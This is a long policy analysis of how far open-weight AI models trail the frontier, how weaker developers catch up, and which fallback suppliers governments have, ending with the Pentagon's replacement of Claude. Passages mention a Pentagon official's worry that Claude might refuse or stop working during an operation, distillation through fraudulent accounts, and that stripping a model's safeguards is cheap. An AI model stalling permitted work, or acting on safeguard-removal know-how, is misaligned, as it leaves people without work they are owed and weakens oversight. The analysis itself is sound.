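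Private tests can also make the lag look too long. Evaluators don't want to send secret questions to a developer's own service, so they often run open models through outside hosting companies. A badly configured host can lower a model's scores without anyone noticing. CAISI avoided this by running the models on its own cloud servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published results, but it still needed a prompt from Z.ai to get GLM-5.2's full mathematics scores, which were 5–10% lower without it. A government that hosts its own copy could make the same mistakes and would then actually lose that performance. CAISI also notes that a limited number of outsiders may have seen the private ARC-AGI-2 questions. If they included developers of closed models, those models' scores would be too high and the measured lag too long.

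Finally, a composite score depends on how much weight each subject gets. CAISI weighted its five subject areas equally, so DeepSeek V4 Pro's one abstract-reasoning test counted as much as three mathematics tests together. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows how much the weighting can matter. On Artificial Analysis's headline index, the lag had been shrinking since 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on the date in the title. Dborin then did the same for 18 separate benchmarks and found an average lag of just under five months, with almost no trend. On coding, open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, while on most other subjects the lag had grown somewhat. As of December 3, Raschka's measurement of the lag, on another index from the same firm, was 93 days.

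### The lag grows between releases

A downloaded model doesn't improve by itself, so its lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind 29 days later.

Open models therefore look best when their lag is measured at launch. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights on July 27, and the model was 95 days behind at launch. If no better open-weight model had appeared in the 100 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag would have grown to 195 days, then dropped to 64 when K3.1 Pro was released. The average over that period would have been 145 days. In general, the average is the lag at launch plus half the time until the next model that improves on it, so more frequent releases shorten the average even if the lag at launch stays the same.

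Epoch AI's daily averages account for this, while the gaps of 4.8 and six months that Cloutier and colleagues found don't. A government can't usually choose when a developer refuses it, so an average is the better basis for a general estimate. If the refusal comes just after a strong open-weight release, the government faces a smaller gap than average.

### A steady lag can hide a widening gap

If the frontier gains *g* points of capability a month and open-weight models stay *L* months behind, the capability gap is *g* × *L*. Faster progress therefore widens the gap even if the lag stays the same.

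At the pace estimated above, about 58 points a month on CAISI's scale, a six-month lag is a gap of about 350 points, which means the frontier model's odds of success on a task are about 7 times the open model's. If the pace doubled, a six-month lag would be a gap of about 700 points, and the frontier model's odds would be about 55 times the open model's. On a task that the frontier model completes 90% of the time, the open model's success rate would drop from about 55% to 14%, even though the lag was still six months.

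There are signs that this happened in late 2026. If Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 scored close to the open-weight models that Raschka matched them with, the best closed score rose by about 14 points in the 12 weeks before September and by 31, to 368, in the 13 weeks after. Thezvi had made the same point in July, writing that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier open models had been, but that "the months are denser now". But on September 1, Mozilla found a gap of 5 points on Epoch AI's index, down from an average of 8 in the first five months of the year. Points on an index also may not be equally hard to gain at every level.

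A wider capability gap doesn't make the government wait longer for a model that reaches a fixed threshold, but it does make the government's results worse in the meantime. In a contest like cyber defense, a steady six-month lag could become a bigger handicap every year.

### A range for late 2026

A defensible estimate is that the best open-weight models lag three to eight months behind the public frontier. The low end comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro's position on a broad index a month after release, and the high end from CAISI's finding for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Six months is a reasonable single estimate. It matches Epoch AI's stricter calculation, CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 and thezvi's guess for Kimi K3, and it is close to the seven months that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in September 2026. The private tests suggest allowing up to ten months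 for work unlike any public benchmark.

All of these figures are below the twelve months Dwarkesh Patel assumed, so his assumption about the lag does not weaken his argument that refusal would fail.

The range assumes that the government will run any open-weight model, including a Chinese one. By Raschka's measure, a government that insisted on American models would have been about three months further behind in December. The range also assumes enough hardware to run the largest models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match the frontier.

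The lag in an individual subject can fall outside the range or shift within it. In cyber, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months, and Epoch AI later found six to seven. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 only on cyber, so their assessment gives no overall lag for it. In professional knowledge work, Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on a chess-style rating scale, meaning graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

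The largest omission from these estimates is unreleased models. Every estimate measures the lag from the date the public could first use a closed model, and the developer may have had that model, or a better one, for months by then. This doesn't affect a government replacing a product it was already buying. But if a developer would have given the government early access to an unreleased model, the refusal sets the government back further than any of these estimates show.

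## How do weaker developers catch up, and could the gap widen?

Most developers of open-weight models have far less computing power than the frontier developers. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet the best open-weight models are only about three to eight months behind the frontier. Weaker developers can stay this close because training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper, and because they can copy the leaders' methods and the behavior of the leaders' models.

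### Training a given capability gets cheaper

Better algorithms or training data let a developer reach an existing level of capability with less computing power. Researchers call this algorithmic or software progress. If the rate is 3× per year, a model that takes 90 days to train today would take 30 days on the same chips a year from now.

Nobody knows the rate very precisely. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 study that puts it at 2–6× per year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% credible interval of 2× to 50×, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3× to 60×. The top of that range matches MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracked the least computing power any model had needed to reach each capability level and got 16× or 60×, depending on the averaging method.

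*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* found only about 1.6×, but it held the data and model size fixed. Epoch AI thinks much of the progress comes from better data, which a developer trying to catch up can also use, so the higher estimates are more relevant here. But they are less certain, because they rely on a few models whose training compute outsiders often have to guess.

How long would a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power need to match the leader's current model? Let *R* be the leader's advantage in computing power (here 10), *s* the annual rate of software progress, and *c* the annual growth in the follower's computing power. If both developers have the same software, the follower catches up after

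12 × log *R* / log(*s* × *c*) months.

| Software progress per year | Follower's computing power stays fixed | Follower's computing power grows 5× per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 40 months | 12 months |
| 3× | 25 months | 10 months |
| 10× | 12 months | 7 months |
| 50× | 7 months | 5 months |

The computing power used to train frontier models has grown about 5× per year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so the last column describes a follower that grows as fast as the leader and stays at a tenth of its size. A follower with a fixed budget would fall between the two columns. Chip performance per dollar improves by about 1.5× per year, so with 10× software progress this follower would wait ten months.

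The seven-month lag in the last column is close to the measured lag of open-weight models, but that isn't strong evidence for the 10× rate, because 3× and 50× also give plausible lags. The formula still explains why a tenfold disadvantage produces such a short lag. The lag grows with the logarithm of the disadvantage, so even a hundredfold disadvantage would only double it to 14 months.

The formula could understate the follower's lag, since some improvements save more at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computing power in a small experiment and 26 times less in an experiment with 30 times as much computing power. If this pattern holds for newer improvements, a developer with a tenth of the computing power benefits less from the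 same one. But the experiments were tiny by current standards, and the paper extrapolates from them by a factor of roughly 100,000.

### Methods spread in both directions

The follower also needs to know the leader's methods. A developer can learn a lot just from seeing that something works. A small academic team knew only the outline of the design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, but came close to reproducing it within seven months. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Cloutier and colleagues describe this as a cycle in which a frontier developer makes an advance, then the others work out what it did and catch up.

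Ideas spread between developers as researchers publish papers, change employers and talk to friends at other companies. Published weights pass on even more, because another developer can start from a finished model instead of training its own. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, describes this sharing as a particular strength of the Chinese companies, which build on each other's models and deliberately share ideas.

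Epoch AI doubts that copied methods could make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. The leaders read the same papers, can inspect the open models, and can afford to hire the followers' best researchers. Copying also takes time, since even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for a new training run. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy what they need.

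### Old capabilities spread while the leaders reach new ones

Cheaper training helps the leaders too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, divide its consequences into two effects:

- The access effect: a given level of performance takes less money to reach, so more developers can reach it. Training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
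- The performance effect: a given amount of money buys better performance, so the developers with the most money can reach levels that nobody has reached before.

Suppose a large company, a medium-sized one and an individual each have a fixed budget, and none can yet afford to train a model with some capability X. As training becomes more efficient, the large company gets X first, then the medium-sized one, and eventually the individual. By then the large company has moved on to capabilities that the other two lack. So if the largest developers all refuse a use, they can withhold each capability only until smaller developers reach it, though by then they usually have newer ones that smaller developers can't supply.

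Pilz and colleagues make an exception for tasks with a performance ceiling. Programs have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so leaders gain almost nothing from further progress and everyone else catches up. The opposite happens in zero-sum competition, where a small advantage over an opponent can be worth a lot. These cases correspond to the fixed and moving thresholds described earlier.

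The basic argument assumes that budgets stay constant, that everybody gets the same efficiency improvements, and that developers can use only models they trained themselves. None of these is true. The largest developers have raised their spending faster than others and now publish much less about their methods, both of which increase their lead. Published weights reduce it, because they let people use a model without paying to train it. The argument is convincing about who gets a new capability first, but it doesn't establish how many months the others need, and the curves in the paper are only illustrative.

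### Running a model gets cheaper too

A government that has obtained a model still has to pay to run it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of achieving a given score on science, mathematics and software tests had been falling by 5–10× per year. To estimate how much of this came from better algorithms, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, where competition keeps profit margins low, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. That left about 3× per year. The decline was much faster for high performance (31× per year in the top group on a science test) than for low performance (1.7×).

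Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls 5–10× per year. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. By December, another model needed only 5 million to do the same. Each token was more expensive, so the total cost fell by only about 3× in eight months, or 5× per year. An Epoch AI estimate of 9× to 900× per year is less useful because it measures the price per token, and newer models often write many more tokens.

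Falling prices let a government do more with a lagging model, though they don't shorten the lag. If prices keep falling 5–10× per year, a government could run five to ten attempts next year for the price of one today, which helps wherever it can check the results. It could also process several times as many documents. The newest capabilities remain expensive, though. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a whole benchmark stayed flat or rose because developers kept releasing larger models that reasoned for longer.

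### How much of the catch-up comes from distillation?

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many prompts, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's work. Developers routinely distill their own large models into cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

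In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. In June, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP.

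The accusations continued after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable to make it. CyberScoop noted that he gave no details of how the government knew. Fable had come out only the month before, according to Nusca (2026), so Moonshot had less than seven weeks to use the public version and could hardly have based most of K3's training on it. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and said that distillation was widespread in both countries, in a statement translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that in September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation.

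Chinese developers almost certainly train on American models' outputs. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) drew on more than 300 papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents that describe increasingly sophisticated ways of doing it. How much the developers gain is much less clear. Anthropic wrote that their rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, but it competes with these companies, and the claim helps justify export controls, which it has long supported.

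The amount of data a developer collected from Claude roughly indicates how much distillation could have helped it. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, assuming about 10,000 tokens per exchange. That is plenty, since DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distill its R1 model into smaller ones. At the same rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would come to 1.5 billion tokens, which seems too little to explain much of its progress. But DeepSeek may have had other accounts that Anthropic missed, or used other companies' models.

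Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes a developer's computing power go several times further, but not ten times. In the worked example, a threefold saving would cut the follower's disadvantage from tenfold to about 3.3-fold, and the wait from seven months to four. This partly double-counts distillation, which already contributes some of the software progress in the formula. The three-month difference is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate of how much lead the leaders could gain by stopping distillation completely.

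The history of the gap doesn't settle how weaker developers catch up or whether the gap could widen. By SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's index, Chinese models went from about 26 points behind American ones in September 2023 to 3 points behind in January 2025, then fell back to 9 points behind by November. *How far behind are open models?* also found that the gap was smallest in January 2025. SCSP acknowledges that the convergence doesn't prove what caused it, and that Chinese engineers have made real advances of their own.

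### Skills that distillation copies badly

A distilled model can nearly match its teacher in one subject and lag far behind in another. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 7 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 93% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97%. On graduate-level science questions it scored 49%, while R1 scored 72%. Epoch AI says that heavily distilled models seem to be more brittle in general, and that small ones often do worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge.

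Distillation also can't copy answers the stronger model refuses to give. Kimi K3 did much better on general benchmarks than on hacking tests, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a set of Claude's answers would contain few examples of such help. The British and American institutes that measured the gap tested the American models with such safeguards turned off.

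This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside Moonshot knows what K3's training data contained. According to Ruberry, Anthropic was warning by late September that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivaled Claude Mythos at hacking. Either Z.ai found another way to train the skill, or the blocked answers mattered less than The Decoder thought.

If the explanation is right, a developer that blocks a kind of output for everyone also keeps it out of competitors' training data, but refusing a contract doesn't have this effect if the developer's public model still answers the same sort of question. Summarizing messages and matching names across databases are ordinary office skills that no developer could block for all its customers, so a refusal to help with surveillance would do little to stop weaker models from learning the skills involved.

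Lambert thinks distillation accounts for a large part of the catch-up but is becoming less relevant. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting feedback on the results. A weaker developer can use a stronger model to write the tasks, but it still needs the computing power to train its own model on them.

### What could make the lag longer?

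The most important risk for followers is falling further behind in computing power. One of China's largest AI data centers, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects a Meta site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and China's own chipmakers are behind. Chinese developers can partly get around this by smuggling chips or renting them abroad.

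Suppose the leader's computing power grows 5× per year but the follower's grows only 2.5×. The leader's computing advantage then doubles every year. If software progress is 10× per year, the follower would need about nine months to match the leader's current model. It would match the model that the leader trains a year from now about 11 months after that model is trained. After about 16 months, the lag would exceed a year. These growth rates are invented, but they suggest that a compute shortage would lengthen the lag gradually, giving a government some warning.

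The gap in capabilities hadn't clearly widened by the spring of 2026. Epoch AI found that the gap in training compute had grown, though not dramatically, and thought the capabilities gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, said the capabilities gap might be widening.

China could also impose export controls by stopping its companies from publishing their best weights. Foreign governments would then have to rely on older Chinese models or on open-weight models from elsewhere, while China's own government would still have the new ones. American restrictions on Chinese models could have a similar effect on American agencies. But Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has defended open-weight models while accusing Moonshot of theft, a distinction that would allow action against particular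 Chinese companies without broad limits on open weights. Restrictions by either country would mostly affect future models, since nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

Developers may also stop publishing their best models for commercial reasons. Alibaba has kept its strongest models closed since mid-2024 while publishing most of the others. Meta, once the leading American advocate of open weights, was reportedly planning to release its next generation closed and offer open versions "eventually". The Chinese company Baidu moved from closed models toward open ones after DeepSeek's success with R1. These decisions can change quickly. A closed model from Alibaba is no use to a government that needs to run its own copy, but Alibaba could still be a willing supplier to the Chinese government.

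Closed developers have two further advantages that could grow. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests they may be able to train their models directly on user feedback, which would be harder to collect for a developer whose customers download the weights. They can also run more copies of better models to speed up their own research. In April 2026, Epoch AI described this benefit as noticeable at most, but expected it to become important within a few years. This benefit could widen the capability gap even if the difference in computing power stayed the same.

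### Models that the leaders keep to themselves

GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate a 114-day delay for Claude Fable, assuming Anthropic finished training Mythos, the model behind it, in mid-February.

The delay between finishing a model and releasing it lengthens the lag only for a government that would have had early access. Suppose a willing supplier is six months behind the public frontier, and a leading developer finishes each model four months before releasing it. If the developer refuses to supply a government that would have bought the public version, that government is set back six months. A government with early access could have started four months sooner, so the same refusal sets it back ten months. If developers hold their models back longer, a refusal sets back the governments that work most closely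 with them even further.

Other governments may still notice an unreleased model's effects. If its developer uses it to find and fix flaws in widely used software, as the leading companies could well do before a release, that software becomes harder for everyone to break into. And if the developer never releases the model, weaker developers can't distill it, so they have to develop the same capabilities themselves.

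## Which suppliers can a particular government turn to?

How far a refusal sets a government back depends on the lag of the best supplier it can use, so the same refusal can delay one government by months and another not at all. For example, American companies such as Anthropic don't sell their models in China, and American agencies face legal and political obstacles to using Chinese models.

### Closed American suppliers

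If only some American developers refuse, the US government can turn to another and lose very little. The scores in Epoch AI's index show how close the developers were on April 23, 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The last column shows how long before that date a public model first scored as high.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 |
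| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 63 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 63 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 77 |

Even these short lags may be overestimates, because the differences in score are smaller than the uncertainty. Muse Spark's true score could be from about 151 to 164. On this index, a refusal by Anthropic alone would not have put the government behind that day, and a refusal by everyone except Meta would have put it about 11 weeks behind.

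SpaceX's AI company, xAI, is harder to place. Its Grok 4 scored 147.4 in July 2025, level with OpenAI's o3, which had come out 12 weeks earlier. So xAI was at most 12 weeks behind, and arguably not behind at all, until GPT-5 scored 150 the following month. But xAI has released newer models since, so a score from 2025 is weak evidence of its position in late 2026. An agency's lag also depends on which version it has installed. An agency still running Grok 4 in April 2026 would have been a year behind the frontier, however good xAI's latest model was.

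### What keeps Chinese models out of American government systems?

If every closed developer refused, the US government would need an open-weight model, and the best ones are Chinese. American law rules out some of them.

The strictest rule, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, requires the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the investment firm behind it. Contractors may not use that AI in their work for the Pentagon. The act also bars intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, and the law firm Freshfields says the restrictions extend to those agencies' contractors.

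The act restricts other Chinese developers much less. It required the Secretary of Defense only to *consider* guidance excluding their models, and only if the Secretary found a risk to national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* summarizes the section as a ban on systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the text doesn't ban all such systems. Unless the Secretary has issued such guidance, section 1532 doesn't stop the Pentagon from running Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model.

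Other measures leave similar openings:

- Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and Baidu are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) reports that the Pentagon can no longer contract with them directly. An agency that downloads free weights doesn't need a contract, however.
- The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and anything built with them, as Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*, reported. The order covers only DeepSeek, and it exempts national security systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026).
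- A bill described in Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) would restrict federal agencies' use of AI from any foreign adversary. Congress still hadn't passed it in October 2026, when its sponsor promoted it in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

The Secretary can also waive section 1532 case by case, even for DeepSeek. The permitted grounds include counterterrorism, operational military activities and "mission critical functions". If every American developer refused, the Pentagon would want a replacement for uses like these, so the law allows exceptions where the government would most need them.

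Politics and security are probably stronger barriers than the law. The White House has accused Moonshot of stealing from an American company, and would have trouble explaining why the Pentagon was running Moonshot's model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the committee on China, warned that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. A military could accept that risk for summarizing news articles, but it could hardly accept it for planning operations against China.

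The best American open-weight model is therefore the natural fallback for the United States. As of December 3, that was Amazon Ergo, about six months behind the frontier by Raschka's measure, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind. Avoiding Chinese models makes a difference only for tasks that frontier models first became able to do between three and six months ago, because both models can do older tasks and neither can do newer ones.

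The six-month figure dates only from December 1, when Amazon published Ergo's weights. The House report, dated eleven days earlier, found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demanded. Earlier in the year, the American fallback was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below OpenAI's o3-mini from January 2025. A government that had to rely on it in May 2026 would have been about 16 months behind.

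Avoiding Chinese models may also set an agency back further in hacking than in other uses. The House committees cited the report that Z.ai's newest open-weight model rivaled Claude Mythos at hacking, and concluded that it was no longer safe to assume Chinese models were six months behind in cyber. The gap they described was five months, only one month less, but an American agency that can't use Z.ai's model may be more than five months behind.

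### What the Chinese military has used

The Chinese military can use any Chinese model, closed or open, and any American one whose weights it can download. Several reports describe it working with models well behind the frontier.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military question-answering system called ChatBIT on Meta's Llama. They trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on about 100,000 military dialogues. They reported that ChatBIT beat models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but didn't explain how they had measured capability or say whether anyone had put the system into service. Meta's head of AI research pointed out that 100,000 dialogues was very little data compared with what such models normally need. The case shows that military researchers thought a small, old model was worth adapting, but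 not that the result was good enough for officers to use.

Other researchers used old American models to produce training data. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. In a 2025 paper, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit considered outside models unsuitable for classified material and wanted a model that could run entirely inside military networks. It used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, by then more than two years old, to summarize software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, to write training examples for a program that classifies social media posts.

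These researchers probably chose old models partly because they were cheap and easy to get, so the papers are only weak evidence that newer models would have been no better. They do show that a refusal to sell in China didn't keep Claude's outputs out of this work. Some of the other research in the review didn't involve language models. For example, the military's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model to run on drones that had lost contact with their operators. A drone has little room for computers, so a larger model would not have fitted.

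DeepSeek became the more common choice once it was available. In October 2025, Reuters found about a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. It also reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University said a system using DeepSeek assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Tenders are better evidence of adequacy than papers, since they show that military buyers wanted the model. But they also reflect a preference for Chinese technology, and the 48-second figure measures the speed of the assessments, not their quality.

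### Israel's own model

Israel had access to American companies' models but still built its own. In March 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was training a language model on intercepted Arabic phone calls and text messages to answer questions about the people it was monitoring. Commercial models could handle formal written Arabic but were poor at the spoken dialects in the intercepts, and the agency couldn't simply connect a public chatbot to its closed network.

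How far a model lags on a general index hardly matters for a task like this. If frontier models handle a dialect badly because their developers have almost no examples of it, an agency with an enormous private collection may do better with a much weaker model. The reports don't establish that Unit 8200 succeeded, though. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the journalists couldn't tell whether the agency had deployed it. Nobody has published its error rate, so it is also unknown whether the model was accurate enough to justify an arrest or an attack.

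### Do licences restrain a government that has the weights?

A permissive licence, such as the MIT licence that DeepSeek used for R1, lets anyone use a model for any purpose. Epoch AI classes DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and gpt-oss-120b as open weights with unrestricted use, so a government could usually run one of these without breaching its licence.

Other licences forbid military use. DeepSeek's original licence for V3 did, and so did Meta's policy for Llama, which also prohibited espionage. ChatBIT's developers used Llama anyway. Meta called the use unauthorized but had no practical way to stop it, because it had little hope of winning a lawsuit against the Chinese army in a Chinese court. Days later, Meta announced that American agencies and their contractors could use Llama for national security, although they would have been more likely than the Chinese army to comply with the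 ban.

American courts wouldn't necessarily stop the US government either. When the federal government infringes a copyright, the owner can sue for compensation but can't get a court order to stop it, and the same rule protects contractors who infringe with the government's consent. It's also unsettled whether copyright covers model weights. A licence could still matter to a cautious agency lawyer, or to a contractor that needs the developer's help later.

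Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. These terms might raise the price for a cloud company that hosts the model for a government. But they are aimed at revenue and wouldn't amount to a refusal of military work.

### What a government has to supply itself

A government that runs downloaded weights has to provide what a closed model's developer would have supplied.

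Raschka's entry for Amazon Ergo lists 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 1,100 gigabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model needs at least 14 chips, or two standard eight-chip servers. Any defense ministry can afford that. But two servers can handle only a limited number of requests at once, and an agency that wanted to process every call it intercepted might need hundreds of servers. A poor country could therefore run the same model as the United States but do much less with it.

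*Secure hosting.* The model has to run on servers in a network cleared for the agency's secrets. Renting those servers from a cloud company is easier than building a data center, but it gives another company the power to refuse. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some of Unit 8200's cloud storage and AI services after The Guardian reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Even a government using an open-weight model can therefore be cut off unless it controls the servers.

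A government needs engineers to install the model, connect it to the agency's databases and find out where it fails. Unit 8200 used reservists who worked for large American technology companies in civilian life, which few other agencies could do. Removing a model's safeguards is comparatively easy, and the House committees estimate that the computing costs a few thousand dollars.

*Private data.* The agency needs examples of its own work to test the model, and it can use more of them to improve it.

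### When does fine-tuning make up for lag?

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. It can lift a weaker model above the task threshold, so that a government doesn't have to wait for a better one. On CAISI's scale, raising a model's success rate from 50% to 80% equals a gain of about 240 points, or about four months of frontier progress at the pace estimated earlier.

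Gains of that size are realistic on narrow tasks. *LoRA Land* (2024), a study by Predibase, fine-tuned ten small open models on each of 31 tasks. On average, the fine-tuned models scored 34 points higher than before and 10 points higher than GPT-4. GPT-4 stayed ahead on broader tests, such as programming and general knowledge. Predibase sells fine-tuning, and it gave GPT-4 no task-specific training, so the comparison favored the small models. The comparison is still roughly the relevant one for a government that has lost access to a general model and has plenty of its own data.

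Specialized training doesn't always work, even with a lot of private data. Bloomberg trained a 50-billion-parameter model, BloombergGPT, partly on its archive of financial documents and announced it in March 2023, the same month as GPT-4. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 did better on most of the tests for which both models had scores, including answering questions about financial reports. BloombergGPT was better at picking out the names of people and companies.

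Fine-tuning is more promising for intercepted dialect than for financial English, because GPT-4 had presumably seen plenty of financial English already. An agency gains most from fine-tuning when it has many examples with correct answers, the public internet has few, and new cases resemble the old ones. Translation and sorting messages by subject often meet these conditions. Planning an attack on an unfamiliar network usually doesn't, since the agency may have few successful examples to train on and the next network will be different. For that kind of task, a government is more likely to have to wait for a better general model.

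## What happened when the Pentagon replaced Claude?

In 2026 the Pentagon replaced Claude with other companies' models in its classified systems. Officials, contractors and reporters described the change in some detail, so it is a useful check on the theory so far. Because the replacements were close to the frontier, the case is better evidence about switching time than about lag.

### From only supplier to supply-chain risk

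At the start of the year, Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available only on unclassified ones, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. The military used Claude through Palantir, a software company whose Maven Smart System analyzes intelligence and helps officers select targets.

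In early January, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later said that Anthropic had asked Palantir whether the raid used Claude. He worried that the software might refuse or stop working during the next such operation, and he took the problem to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Michael recalled in an interview that it was a "whoa moment" for the leadership because they had no alternative supplier (Ma 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). Anthropic told Axios that it had not discussed particular operations with the Pentagon or, outside routine technical conversations, with partners.

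Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the court's opinion. In January, Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on February 26. President Trump then ordered agencies to stop using Claude and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply-chain risk, which also barred contractors from using it in military work. On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days, by September 2.

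The Pentagon had little trouble finding other suppliers. In February a source told Axios that xAI had already accepted "all lawful use" at any level of classification. OpenAI signed its agreement on the day of the deadline. Michael said he wanted every company on the same terms "because I need redundancy". *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that generals and combatant commanders also began calling small defense AI startups. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with more companies. By October it was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, according to an interview with Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, summarized in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026).

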